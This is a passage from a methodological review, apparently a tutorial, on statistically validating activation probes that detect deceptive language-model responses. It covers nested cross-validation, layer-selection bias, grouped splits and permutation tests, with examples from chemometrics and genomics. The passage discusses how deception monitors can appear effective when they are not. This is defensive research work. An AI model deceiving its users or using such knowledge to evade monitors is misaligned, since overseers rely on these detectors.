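Chemometric software automates much of this. The function in KODAMA's *Cross-Validation with PLS-DA* sets aside a tenth of the samples before it scales anything or chooses the number of latent variables. It can also keep groups of samples together, but the user must supply the groups because it treats every row as independent by default. The manual's example scales a whole table before calling the function. This leak is probably small, because means and standard deviations don't depend on the labels, but it shows how easily a preprocessing step can end up outside the cross-validation loop.

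The team may select different settings in each of the five outer folds. This is acceptable because the final average evaluates the procedure rather than any one probe. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same point about ordinary cross-validation, and recommends using the model built on all the samples for future predictions. The team would therefore run steps 3 to 5 once more on all 50 scenarios to obtain its detector. It should also report the settings selected in each fold. If the selected layers are 30, 31, 31, 33 and 30, the signal is probably concentrated around those layers. If they are 4, 71, 22, 50 and 38, either the layers are about equally good or the scores are mostly noise.

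### Selecting variables before splitting

Nested cross-validation does not help if the team has already used all the data to select variables. Camacho demonstrates this with a null example, a dataset of random numbers in which there is nothing to find. It has 20 samples and 1,000 variables, all unrelated to the quantity $y$ that the model has to predict. The measure of success is

$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{SS_y}$$

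where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for a sample that the model has not seen and $SS_y$ is the sum of squares of $y$. A perfect model has a $Q^2$ of 1, and a useless one has a $Q^2$ near or below 0.

Camacho selected variables on all 20 samples before running nested cross-validation, and prediction looked fairly good, with one latent variable as the best choice. Moving the selection into the inner loop correctly showed no predictive power.

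With 20 samples, the strongest of 1,000 unrelated variables typically has a correlation of about 0.7 with $y$. Choosing that variable before cross-validation uses the samples that will later be held out, so the variable already tends to match $y$ in them. A probe builder would make the same mistake by using the whole dataset to choose the 100 activation entries that differ most between honest and deceptive responses.

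Published research has contained this mistake. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined two cancer datasets on which earlier researchers had reported very low error rates using only two or three genes. One dataset contained measurements of 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them tumours. When cross-validation took place within the search for genes, a discriminant rule with three genes had an error rate of 6.5%. When they repeated the search in every fold, the error rate was about 15%. On the other dataset, of 72 leukaemia samples, it rose from zero to about 5%.

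The bias only exaggerated real differences in these two datasets. Ambroise and McLachlan also shuffled the colon labels 20 times, which removed any real relation between genes and diagnosis. A support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the margin between classes, still had a cross-validated error near zero when 128 genes were selected once using all the samples. The estimated error was 40–45% when the selection was repeated in every fold. Randomly guessing "tumour" as often as tumours occur in the data would give an error of about 46%.

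Tuning a few settings causes less bias than selecting variables, but the bias is still substantial. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples and 6,000 features with no difference between the classes, so the true error was 50%. They tuned two classifiers by cross-validation and recorded the lowest error found. The lowest error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, a method related to the difference of means that ignores features that differ only weakly between classes. It averaged 41.7% for a support vector machine, even though they reselected the features in every fold and tuned only two parameters outside the loop.

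Nested cross-validation gave an error rate of 54.2% for shrunken centroids. Varma and Simon attribute the extra 4.2 points to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but a smaller training set can't make a classifier worse than chance when there is nothing to learn. A likelier cause is that leaving out one sample leaves 19 in its class and 20 in the other. The mean of the smaller class is slightly noisier, so it tends to lie further from the omitted sample. Leaving out larger folds with equal numbers from each class avoids this imbalance.

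None of these experiments used activations. However, the bias arises from choosing among many candidates with few labels, and probe builders do that too.

### Choosing one of 80 layers

The layer is often the setting with the most candidates. Suppose the activations contain no information about deception, the 200 responses are independent, and the team measures cross-validated accuracy at every layer. The standard error of each accuracy is about

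$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. If the 80 layers were independent, the best would on average be 2.43 standard errors above chance, which is 58.6%. A report that gave only this layer's accuracy would appear to show a weak but real signal.

Neighbouring layers are not independent, because each layer adds only one vector to the running total. Suppose the accuracy estimates of any two layers have correlation $\rho$. Each layer's chance error then consists of a part that all layers share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every layer up or down together and averages zero, so choosing the best layer gains nothing from it. Only the layer's own part contributes, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the standard error. The best of 80 layers then averages

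$$0.5 + 0.035\times 2.43\times\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

| Correlation between layers | Average accuracy of the best null layer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% |
| 0.5 | 56.1% |
| 0.9 | 52.7% |
| 0.99 | 50.9% |

Correlation between layers therefore reduces the bias, but removes it only if all layers always give the same result. In a real model, layers 20 and 21 may be almost interchangeable while layers 5 and 75 are not, so no single value of $\rho$ fits every pair of layers exactly.

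Measurements on real data show that choosing among correlated candidates can still cause a large bias. In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl applied 124 variants of ten common classifiers to the same samples of gene data with shuffled labels. On 102 prostate samples, the median error was 52%, but the best variant typically had an error of 41%. On the colon data, the best variant typically had an error of 31%, against a median of 43%. The colon result is less dramatic than it looks because always answering "tumour" gives an error of 35%.

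Much of the bias came from choosing between types of classifier, and a smaller part came from choosing their settings. A team that tries logistic regression, the difference of means and PLS-DA and reports the best result is making the same kind of choice. Boulesteix and Strobl also found, this time with the true labels, that the best variant's error hardly changed when they discarded up to 40% of the samples. Each classifier gets worse with less data, but the scores also become noisier, so the best score benefits more from chance, enough to offset the loss.

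Selection bias can be small. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on predicting chemical activity from molecular structure, notes that the bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports negligible bias for PLS-based probes of whether a language model's answer is correct. Nested cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.905 on Qwen2-7B, compared with 0.910 for standard cross-validation, and 0.788 on GPT-2-Large, compared with 0.761. The standard figures use a fixed eight dimensions rather than the best-scoring number for each model. The comparison suggests that using eight dimensions introduced little bias, but it does not measure the bias from reporting the best of many layers.

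*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple way to choose a layer fairly. The researchers cross-validated a difference-of-means probe at all 32 layers of a model using only training data, kept each pair in the same fold, and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. They then tested their probes on separate datasets that they hadn't used to choose the layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes probes with 8,192 inputs trained on only 100 prompts, with the penalty chosen in an inner loop. This keeps the choice of penalty from biasing the accuracy measured at each layer, but picking the best layer afterwards is a further selection outside the loop.

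A choice made without leakage can still be bad if the validation data are unlike the data the detector will be used on. For two probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type, von Klinski and colleagues found that their general validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5 of 80. They used role-play data to choose layers 22 and 36 instead, and reported both versions. Moving the first probe from layer 4 to layer 22 raised its AUROC from 0.645 to 0.862 on one test but lowered it from 0.520 to 0.170 on another. At layer 36, the second probe scored 0.956 on one test and 0.000 on another, where it ranked every pair in the wrong order. No method of splitting the training data could have revealed these differences between tests.

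### Keeping related samples together

The procedure above keeps all responses to a scenario in the same fold because they resemble each other. Spectroscopists face the same problem when they measure one patient several times. If some of the patient's spectra are in the training set and others are in the test set, a model can match the test spectra to the training spectra and output the same diagnosis without having learned anything about the disease.

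*Combination of Raman spectroscopy and chemometrics* (Khristoforova, Bratchenko and Bratchenko, 2022) reviews 57 papers on Raman spectroscopy, which identifies molecules by how they scatter laser light. It concludes that about 70% of the papers might contain unsupported or invalid results, and improper splitting was one of the common faults. One study recorded 15 spectra from each of 29 serum samples, split the spectra rather than the samples at random, and obtained an AUROC of 0.94. The review recommends holding out all of one patient's spectra at a time.

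It can't show how much of the 0.94 was due to leakage. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) uses constructed datasets to show how large the effect can be. In one, accuracy was 97.0% when the same people appeared in the training and test data, and 71.0% when each person was left out in turn. In another, where each sample was an eye, keeping both of a patient's eyes on the same side of the split reduced accuracy from 95.0% to 81.5%.

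With matched pairs, leakage can make a probe look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports this for activations. Each pair was one example with and without a conflict between a text and the model's memory. A random split of the rows often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so the test activation was nearly a copy of a training activation with the opposite label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, far below chance, but rose to 56% when the researchers kept pairs together. The best layer reached about 88%.

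The invented dataset would have both problems. In a random five-fold split of its 200 rows, more than 99% of test responses would have another response to the same scenario in the training data. Some of these training responses would share the test response's label and others would not, so the team could not predict the direction of the error.

The inner folds need the same grouping as the outer folds. *The Confidence Manifold* kept groups together in its outer folds but only balanced the classes in its inner folds. Its final scores still came from held-out groups, but leakage between inner folds can lead to choosing the wrong settings.

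The right way to group the data depends on the intended use. Camacho's second rule is that the test set should be consistent with the model's real application. Probes for a search engine have to handle new queries, so *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) assigns all the documents for one query to the same split. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a harder test by holding out one of eight scenario types at a time. It also analyses the Chinese and English versions separately, so a translation of a test scenario can't appear in training.

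Samples can belong to several groups at once. The responses that von Klinski and colleagues collected share role-played characters as well as questions, so splitting by question leaves the same characters on both sides of the split. If the detector has to work on new characters, the team needs to hold out characters as well.

Splitting by group removes the leakage but does not add any independent samples. If the probe always gets all four responses to a scenario right or all four wrong, the 200 responses count as only 50, and the standard error at chance is

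$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}} \approx 0.071$$

or 7.1 percentage points. The best of 80 independent null layers would then average 67.2%, and even with a correlation of 0.9 between layers it would average 55.4%.

Real responses usually fall somewhere in between. If $m$ responses share a scenario and $r$ is the correlation between their successes, the effective number of responses is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

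With $m=4$ and $r=0.3$, the 200 responses are equivalent to about 105 independent ones, and the standard error is 4.9 points. A matched design can make $r$ smaller, because a topic that raises all four scores in a scenario makes the probe more likely to classify the two deceptive responses correctly and the two honest ones incorrectly. The team can estimate the uncertainty without knowing $r$ by repeatedly drawing 50 whole scenarios with replacement and recalculating the result each time.

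### Random and systematic splits

Chemometricians disagree about whether to assign samples to the training set at random. Many use the Kennard-Stone algorithm, which starts with the two samples furthest apart and repeatedly adds the sample furthest from those already chosen. The selected samples form the training set, and the rest form the validation set. A variant called SPXY also accounts for differences in the labels. Both methods are designed to make the training set cover the full range of variation.

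Xu and Goodacre (2018), in *On Splitting Training and Validation Set*, compared the Kennard-Stone and SPXY algorithms with several types of random split. They simulated three classification problems, with 30, 100 or 1,000 samples, on which the best possible model would be 97.5%, 90% and 65.6% accurate. They generated 1,000 further samples for each problem as a blind test. On the two harder problems, some Kennard-Stone and SPXY splits gave 100% accuracy on the validation set, which no classifier could achieve on new samples.

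Xu and Goodacre suggest that the algorithms may be too good at choosing representative training samples. The unusual samples go into training, and the validation set is left with those that closely resemble them. The settings chosen from these splits were still mostly reasonable, because selection only requires the candidates to be in roughly the right order. Selection failed when several candidates tied at 100%. With 1,000 samples, the splitting method hardly mattered. The simulated data had only 10 variables, so the experiments don't show what happens with thousands.

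A systematic method always produces the same split, which makes its results stable but hides how uncertain they are. *Non-Destructive Detection of the Freshness of Air-Modified Mutton Based on Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* reports that random splits gave an $R^2$, the share of variance explained, between 0.57 and 0.72, and this spread is useful information about the uncertainty. The paper recommends SPXY, a systematic method, which gave 0.63 with a lower prediction error. But choosing a splitting method by its error on the prediction set is a form of leakage.

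Systematic selection is still used. *From Benchtop to Handheld Systems* used Kennard-Stone to divide 99 butter samples before any preprocessing, and kept 19 of them out of all model fitting. The researchers then used those 19 to choose the best models, so those models' scores are probably somewhat too high. *Improving data splitting for classification applications in spectrochemical analyses* proposes a compromise that adds random changes to a Kennard-Stone split.

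For probes, random splits by scenario are better than Kennard-Stone. Applying Kennard-Stone to individual responses would cause the leakage that grouping prevents. After choosing one response for training, the algorithm would pass over near-copies until the end, so they would tend to land in the validation set. The team can balance the folds by scenario type and repeat the random split several times to see how much the result varies. If the team can label only some of its responses, Kennard-Stone might help it choose varied training examples, provided the team has already set aside a random test set.

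### Testing whether a new method helps

Kantamneni and colleagues applied the separation between selection and testing to a whole research question, whether sparse autoencoders improve probes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents an activation using a few features from a dictionary of thousands or more. Many of these features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts, so a probe built on them might need fewer examples or be less easily misled.

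The researchers imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods, who chooses the one with the highest validation AUROC and only then looks at its test AUROC. They compared a quiver of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours, with the same quiver plus autoencoder probes. If the new probes are useful, adding them should raise the test score of whichever method the practitioner chooses. They point out that training probes on many autoencoders, picking the best by its test score and comparing it with ordinary probes would have favoured the autoencoders by giving them more chances to score well by luck.

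Adding autoencoder probes to the practitioner's options slightly lowered average test performance when data were plentiful and balanced. The practitioner chose one on 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding them also gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. When labels were wrong or the type of text changed, the validation data no longer represented the test data, so the researchers compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on the changed text.

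The results also depended on the baseline. Autoencoder probes that could use features from every token beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets. That figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine tokens and the researchers used validation data to choose between the versions.

Kantamneni and colleagues' own procedure had some leakage. They chose which autoencoders to study by average test score, but this should have helped the autoencoders, so it does not weaken the negative result. They also used the layer on which the ordinary methods performed best, which may have favoured those methods. They conclude that current sparse autoencoders offer no consistent advantage for probing, but present this as one piece of evidence about the technique, not a general verdict on it.

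## Testing whether the result could be chance

Nested cross-validation removes the bias from a score, but the score can still be high by chance. Suppose it gives an AUROC of 0.62 on the invented dataset. With only 50 scenarios, a probe that has learned nothing about deception could sometimes score that high. A permutation test reruns the same analysis many times on shuffled labels to estimate how often this would happen.

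### The procedure

1. Run the whole analysis on the real labels and record the result, here an AUROC of 0.62.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that each response keeps its activation but may change from "honest" to "deceptive" or the reverse.
3. Run the whole analysis again, including every choice of scaling, layer and penalty, and record the new AUROC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ shuffled results.
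5. Count the shuffled results that are at least as large as the real one, call this number $b$, and compute

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

If the team runs 999 shuffles and four of them reach 0.62 or more, then $p = 5/1000 = 0.005$. If the labels were unrelated to the activations, a result at least this good would turn up about once in 200 analyses. The p-value differs from the probability that the team's result is due to chance, which also depends on how plausible a signal was beforehand.

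The formula adds 1 because the real labelling counts as one of the arrangements. If the labels are meaningless, the real result is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 results, so its chance of being in the top five is 5 in 1,000. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that the common alternative, $b/B$, gives too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, 9.5% of results from meaningless labels would count as significant. The alternative can also give a p-value of exactly zero. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero by chance, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them.

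With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(1+B)$, so 99 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.01. The p-value also varies slightly from one set of shuffles to another. When the true value is near 0.005, 999 shuffles will usually give a p-value between about 0.001 and 0.01.

Step 3 has to repeat every choice that used the labels. If it does, the test is fair even when the analysis is biased, because the shuffled results have the same bias. In the noise experiments with PLS-DA, choosing the number of latent variables by cross-validation raised the average accuracy to 67%. Shuffled labels would also average about 67% under that procedure, so a real result of 67% would have a p-value near 0.5. The test corrects only the p-value, so the 67% would still be a misleading estimate of accuracy.

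### Shuffling within scenarios

A shuffle should exchange only labels that could have been exchanged if the activations contained no information about deception. Each scenario in the invented dataset has two honest and two deceptive responses, so the team should shuffle the four labels within each scenario. There are six ways to do this:

$$\text{DDHH, DHDH, DHHD, HDDH, HDHD, HHDD}$$

Fifty scenarios give $6^{50}$ arrangements, or about $8\times10^{38}$, so 999 random shuffles will almost certainly all differ. Every fold also keeps equal numbers of each class.

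Shuffling all 200 labels freely would leave only about 38% of scenarios with two of each label. A topic that raises all four scores in a scenario has little effect on AUROC when the scenario is balanced, but adds noise when three of the four responses share a label. The shuffled results would then vary more than they should, and the test could miss a real signal.

When every sample in a group has the same label, shuffling individual samples causes the opposite error. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested probes on the embeddings of neural networks that process recordings of brain activity. One task was to tell Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, using 11,267 short segments from 59 people. When Zare shuffled the diagnoses between people, one network's AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.090. The standard deviation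 would be about 0.005 if the segments were independent and the classes about equal in size. The real AUROC of 0.687 had a p-value of 0.02, since one of 100 shuffles scored at least as high. Shuffling the segments would have made the same AUROC look more than 30 standard deviations above chance.

In the seizure detection study, each patient contributed segments with and without seizures, so Zare shuffled the labels within each patient. None of the 100 shuffles produced an AUROC near the real value of 0.793. The team should likewise shuffle labels within each scenario.

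### Taking the best of 80 layers

If the inner loop of nested cross-validation chooses the layer, repeating the analysis repeats that choice too. But many teams cross-validate a probe at every layer and report the best one. They then need to compare its score with the best layer of each shuffle. Let $A_\ell$ be the score at layer $\ell$ with the real labels and $A_\ell^{(k)}$ the score in shuffle $k$. The p-value is

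$$p = \frac{1+\#\{k : \max_\ell A_\ell^{(k)} \ge \max_\ell A_\ell\}}{1+B}$$

where # means "the number of".

Suppose the best layer classifies 60% of 200 independent responses correctly. At any single layer, chance would produce accuracy this high about 3 times in 1,000. If the 80 layers were independent, at least one of them would reach 60% by chance about 20% of the time. A team that used the real labels to choose the layer, then shuffled the labels only at that layer, would report $p = 0.003$ instead of about 0.2.

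Neighbouring layers are correlated, so the right p-value is somewhere between these two. The maximum accounts for the correlation automatically, provided the team applies the same shuffle at every layer. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this correlation in a 48-layer network that predicts protein structure. With a 5% threshold at each layer, about 70% of label shuffles crossed the threshold in at least one layer, compared with the 91% expected if the layers had been independent.

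The same problem affects claims about where a signal first appears. A common rule requires several consecutive layers above the threshold, but correlated layers tend to cross it together. In the protein network, shuffled labels produced three such layers in a row 12–17% of the time, and five in a row 4–7% of the time. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had already chosen five, after simulations in which they knew where the signal began. Another network might need a different number, which researchers could find by shuffling its labels.

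Repeating everything for each shuffle can take a lot of computation. The full search over settings for the invented dataset trained 60,000 probes, so a test with 999 shuffles would train about 60 million. Fixing the token position and scaling in advance reduces this to 10 million, and some types of probe allow a much larger reduction in computation.

### Choosing the statistic

A permutation test can use any measure of performance, but some measures detect weak signals better than others. Chemometricians often use $Q^2$, which depends on squared prediction errors. Squared errors suit quantities such as concentration but work less well for classes. If a deceptive response has the label $+1$, $Q^2$ penalizes a prediction of $3$ as much as a prediction of $-1$, although $3$ is on the correct side of the boundary. *Discriminant Q2 (DQ2) for improved discrimination in PLSDA models* (2008) introduced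 a version that ignores errors beyond the label, so a prediction of $3$ receives no penalty. In simulations, this version could detect smaller effects at a significant level than ordinary $Q^2$.

In 2012, metabolomics researchers compared these two measures with AUROC and the number of misclassifications. They started with data from healthy people's blood samples and added known differences of various sizes to half of the samples. One dataset had measurements of 101 lipids in 96 samples, and the added differences were changes seen in a nutrition study. The others were nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra with 420 readings each, and the added difference was a simulated signal of the pesticide aldrin. The researchers ran PLS-DA in nested cross-validation, using each measure both to choose the number of latent variables and to judge the result, and shuffled the labels 2,000 or 3,000 times.

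The table gives the approximate size of the difference each measure needed to reach $p \le 0.05$. The NMR column covers datasets of 60 spectra.

| Measure | Lipids (multiple of the original dietary change) | NMR (multiple of the average aldrin level in blood) |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassifications | 0.55 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 20 |
| Discriminant $Q^2$ | 0.85 | 35 |
| $Q^2$ | 1 | 40 |

The researchers recommended AUROC or the number of misclassifications for problems with two classes. These measures were more sensitive than the $Q^2$ measures, partly because of model selection. Selecting models with them usually gave four to six latent variables, while selecting with the $Q^2$ measures gave one to three. Models with more latent variables gave predictions further from zero, which $Q^2$ penalises even when the class is right. However, when the difference between the classes was small, the models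 selected with the more sensitive measures gave predictions that varied more between random splits.

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on activations. The argument against $Q^2$ should still apply to any probe that regresses on class labels, and AUROC is already the usual measure for probes. The team should choose its measure before seeing the results. If it tries four measures and reports the one with the smallest p-value, it must also repeat that selection in each shuffle.

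### Misleading checks on the fitted model

A permutation test of training accuracy is uninformative when the probe can fit any labelling. With an unpenalised probe on the invented dataset, all 999 shuffles would match the real training accuracy of 100%, so $p$ would be 1 even if the signal were strong.

Metabolomics papers often use a plot that combines fit and prediction. The software repeatedly shuffles the labels, refits PLS-DA, and records $R^2$, the share of label variance that the model fits, and $Q^2$, which measures prediction. It plots both against the correlation between the shuffled and real labels, fits a straight line to each set of points, and extends the lines to zero correlation. *Targeted lipidomics meets transcriptomics* describes a typical rule, applied after 200 shuffles, that the model has not overfitted if $R^2$ exceeds $Q^2$ and the $Q^2$ line meets the vertical axis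 below zero.

Almost any model can pass this rule. When labels are meaningless, predictions on held-out samples should give a $Q^2$ of zero or less, and a flexible model will have an $R^2$ above its $Q^2$ because it can fit the noise. *Stratum-specific serum metabolic reprogramming in Saanen goats with graded Brucella serological reactivity* compared three groups of goats by PLS-DA. It reported intercepts of about $-0.6$ for $Q^2$ and 0.90–0.93 for $R^2$, and concluded that the models did not overfit. But an $R^2$ intercept of 0.9 means the models fitted random labels almost perfectly. The models would fail the stricter rule in *Solvent Extraction and Identification of Active Anticariogenic Metabolites in Piper cubeba L*, which requires an $R^2$ intercept below 0.3–0.4 and a $Q^2$ intercept below 0.05.

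The differences between the goats may still be real, since the $Q^2$ values with the true labels were 0.54–0.84. The researchers ran 1,000 shuffles, so they could have counted how many reached those values. An intercept describes the typical shuffled result, whereas a p-value depends on the most extreme ones. The intercept is more useful for finding leaks, because a $Q^2$ clearly above zero on shuffled labels suggests that information about the test samples has reached the model.

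A very small dataset can make a permutation test almost useless. *Analysis of Metabolic Differences Between Marselan and Cabernet Sauvignon Grape Berries* had three samples per group and a $Q^2$ intercept above zero, and sensibly stopped treating PLS-DA as main evidence. Six samples can form two groups of three in only ten ways if swapping the group names makes no difference, so even a perfect separation could not have a p-value below 0.1.

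The assignment of samples to folds can also affect whether a model appears significant. Triba, Le Moyec and colleagues (2015), in *PLS/OPLS models in metabolomics*, warn that the popular program SIMCA assigns samples by their order in the table. Reordering the rows, while keeping each label with its sample, sometimes reversed the conclusion about significance. A team can avoid this by averaging over several random splits, both for the real labels and for each shuffle of the labels.

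### Control tasks in language-model research

Researchers who study language models have used random labels for years, though mostly for a different purpose. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's accuracy reflects what a model represents or what the probe can memorise. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

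| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer was much better at memorising arbitrary labels. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

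In a permutation test, a probe trained on shuffled labels should score near chance on new samples, because nothing it learned should help. In a control task, most test words also occur in training, so memorising their labels helps, and a linear probe scored 71%. The control task measures how much a probe could achieve by recognising words, not the probability that chance alone would produce a given result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, omits this distinction by describing a control task simply as random labels assigned to inputs.

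Control-task accuracy can also be hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that reached 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels. This made it look like the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can contain the information needed for a control task. An activation that identifies a word already contains much of what the probe needs.

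A team could use the same idea to test a deception detector for a suspected confound. If the same role-played characters appear in the training and test data, the team could give each character a random label and train a probe to predict it. A high score would show that the probe can distinguish the characters, so it could also use any link between character and deception in the real labels.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of comparison. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed, which happens more often for activations from early in the reasoning. One control gives every position in the reasoning a fixed random label, to measure how much a probe could gain from position alone. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50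 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The shuffled probes reused the penalties chosen for the real labels, so they did not quite repeat the whole procedure, but this is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

### "Excess Separability"

The most detailed recent use of a permutation test on activations is in *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), which studies benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Braun trained probes to separate questions that may have been in the training data from similar ones that probably weren't. Deception probes face the same statistical problem.

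Braun used ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, because it makes the shuffles very cheap. If $X$ contains the training activations and $y$ their labels, the predicted score for a held-out activation $x$ is

$$\hat{u} = \left[x^{\top}(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}\right]y$$

The part in brackets contains no labels. Braun computes it once for every sample, using only the folds that exclude that sample, and stacks the results in a matrix $\Pi$, called a smoother. Multiplying $\Pi$ by a shuffled set of labels gives exactly the held-out scores of a probe retrained on those labels. With 1,000 questions per class and 2,048 columns, building the matrix took 6.5 seconds and 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds more. Braun estimates that retraining the probe for each shuffle would have taken 1.9 hours.

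The shortcut requires a penalty that does not depend on the labels. A team that tunes $\lambda$ can compute one matrix for each candidate value and choose $\lambda$ again in every shuffle. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, because its scores are not linear in the labels. It does work for the difference of means if the classes stay balanced, as they do when the team shuffles within scenarios.

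Braun also tested an item bootstrap, which needs less computation than the permutation test because it resamples the test questions but keeps the trained probe fixed. In simulations with no contamination, a test at the 5% level should give a false positive at most 5% of the time. The false positive rate was 3.0–8.7% for the bootstrap, depending on the settings, and 2.0–2.5% for the permutation test. The bootstrap measures how much the score depends on the choice of test questions, but doesn't account for how much the probe would change with different training data. The permutation test accounts for both, though it was somewhat stricter than necessary in these simulations.

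The simulations also ruled out a natural way to correct for differences in style. Braun first subtracted the accuracy of a classifier that used only surface features, such as length and spelling patterns, from the probe's accuracy. Without contamination, the false positive rate rose from 3% to 99% as the number of surface features grew from 96 to 1,200. The added features made the surface classifier less accurate, which inflated the probe's advantage over it.

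Braun therefore tested how the probe's accuracy changes across layers, which stays the same if a constant is subtracted from every layer's accuracy. But surface differences can also be easier to detect at some layers than at others. To correct for that, Braun split the reference questions into two groups with about as much surface difference as the real classes, measured how accurately a probe separated them at each layer, and subtracted that accuracy from the original probe's. In one set of simulations, subtracting this baseline reduced the false positive rate from 72% to 5%.

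Braun then applied the procedure to a 1.4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. They had taken a random part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and inserted it into the training data either 7 or 50 times. Random assignment ruled out systematic differences between the seen and unseen questions. Braun ran four tests:

| Copies in training data | Text given to the probe | Original p-value | Corrected p-value |
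|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

There were reasons to doubt the third result, although it looked like a detection. Fifty copies should leave a stronger trace than seven, and the question-only test on the same items gave an effect in the opposite direction. The result was also significant only after subtracting a baseline that depended on a random split of the reference questions, and the shuffles had kept this baseline fixed.

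When Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled results. Braun added random noise of that size to the shuffled results and recomputed the p-values. The ratio for the apparent detection was 1.31, so the added noise raised the standard deviation to $\sqrt{1+1.31^2}\approx1.65$ times the original. If the results are normally distributed, a p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing by 1.65 gives about 1.5, or a p-value near 0.07, close to Braun's 0.0745.

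The correction assumes that the baseline's error is normally distributed and independent of the shuffled results, which Braun acknowledges is only approximately true. Ignoring the error was still clearly worse. The simulations had not revealed the problem because the feature used to split their reference questions closely tracked the actual source of surface variation, but on real text it was only a rough substitute for that source.

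Probe builders could make the same mistake whenever they subtract an estimated baseline. A shuffled-label test also cannot show whether a working probe is better than a working word-count classifier, because shuffling the labels makes both useless. To compare them, the team could resample whole scenarios, retrain both classifiers on each resample, and test them on the scenarios left out of that resample.

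### Confounds, usefulness and new data

A confound passes a permutation test because it is related to the labels. Zare trained probes to identify which of two datasets a brain recording came from, and they had an AUROC of 1.000 for all five networks tested. With shuffled labels, their AUROC averaged 0.488–0.506. The datasets differed in country, equipment and patients, so the probes might have used any of these. If all the patients in one dataset had been ill and all those in the other healthy, the same probes would have appeared to diagnose the illness perfectly.

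Braun found a similar problem with WikiMIA, a collection that uses publication date to separate texts a model may have seen from later ones. The test gave significant results for both models, but a classifier with no access to either model could separate the two groups of texts with about 86% accuracy. Braun therefore declined to interpret the results as evidence of contamination.

A small p-value also does not mean that a detector is useful. With 100 independent responses per class, an AUROC of 0.60 is about 2.4 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value near 0.007. If the scores are normal with equal variances, the detector would catch about 2.5% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. With 10,000 responses per class, an AUROC of 0.51 would be just as significant, but the detector would catch only 1.1% at the same false-positive rate.

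A permutation test also does not show how a probe will perform on other data, because every shuffle uses the same responses. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* used shuffled labels to check that its probes detected correct medical answers and not an accidental pattern in the activations. With shuffled labels, the probes averaged close to chance, yet the real probes' AUROC fell by 0.12 on one new collection of exam questions and by 0.21 on another. An audit therefore needs other tests, such as the held-out harm categories and length-matched examples required in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026).

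## Testing on data produced elsewhere

As the ovarian cancer test showed, holding out samples cannot reveal a fault that affects the whole dataset, and cross-validation has the same limit. External validation, which tests the finished probe on separately produced data, can reveal such a fault.

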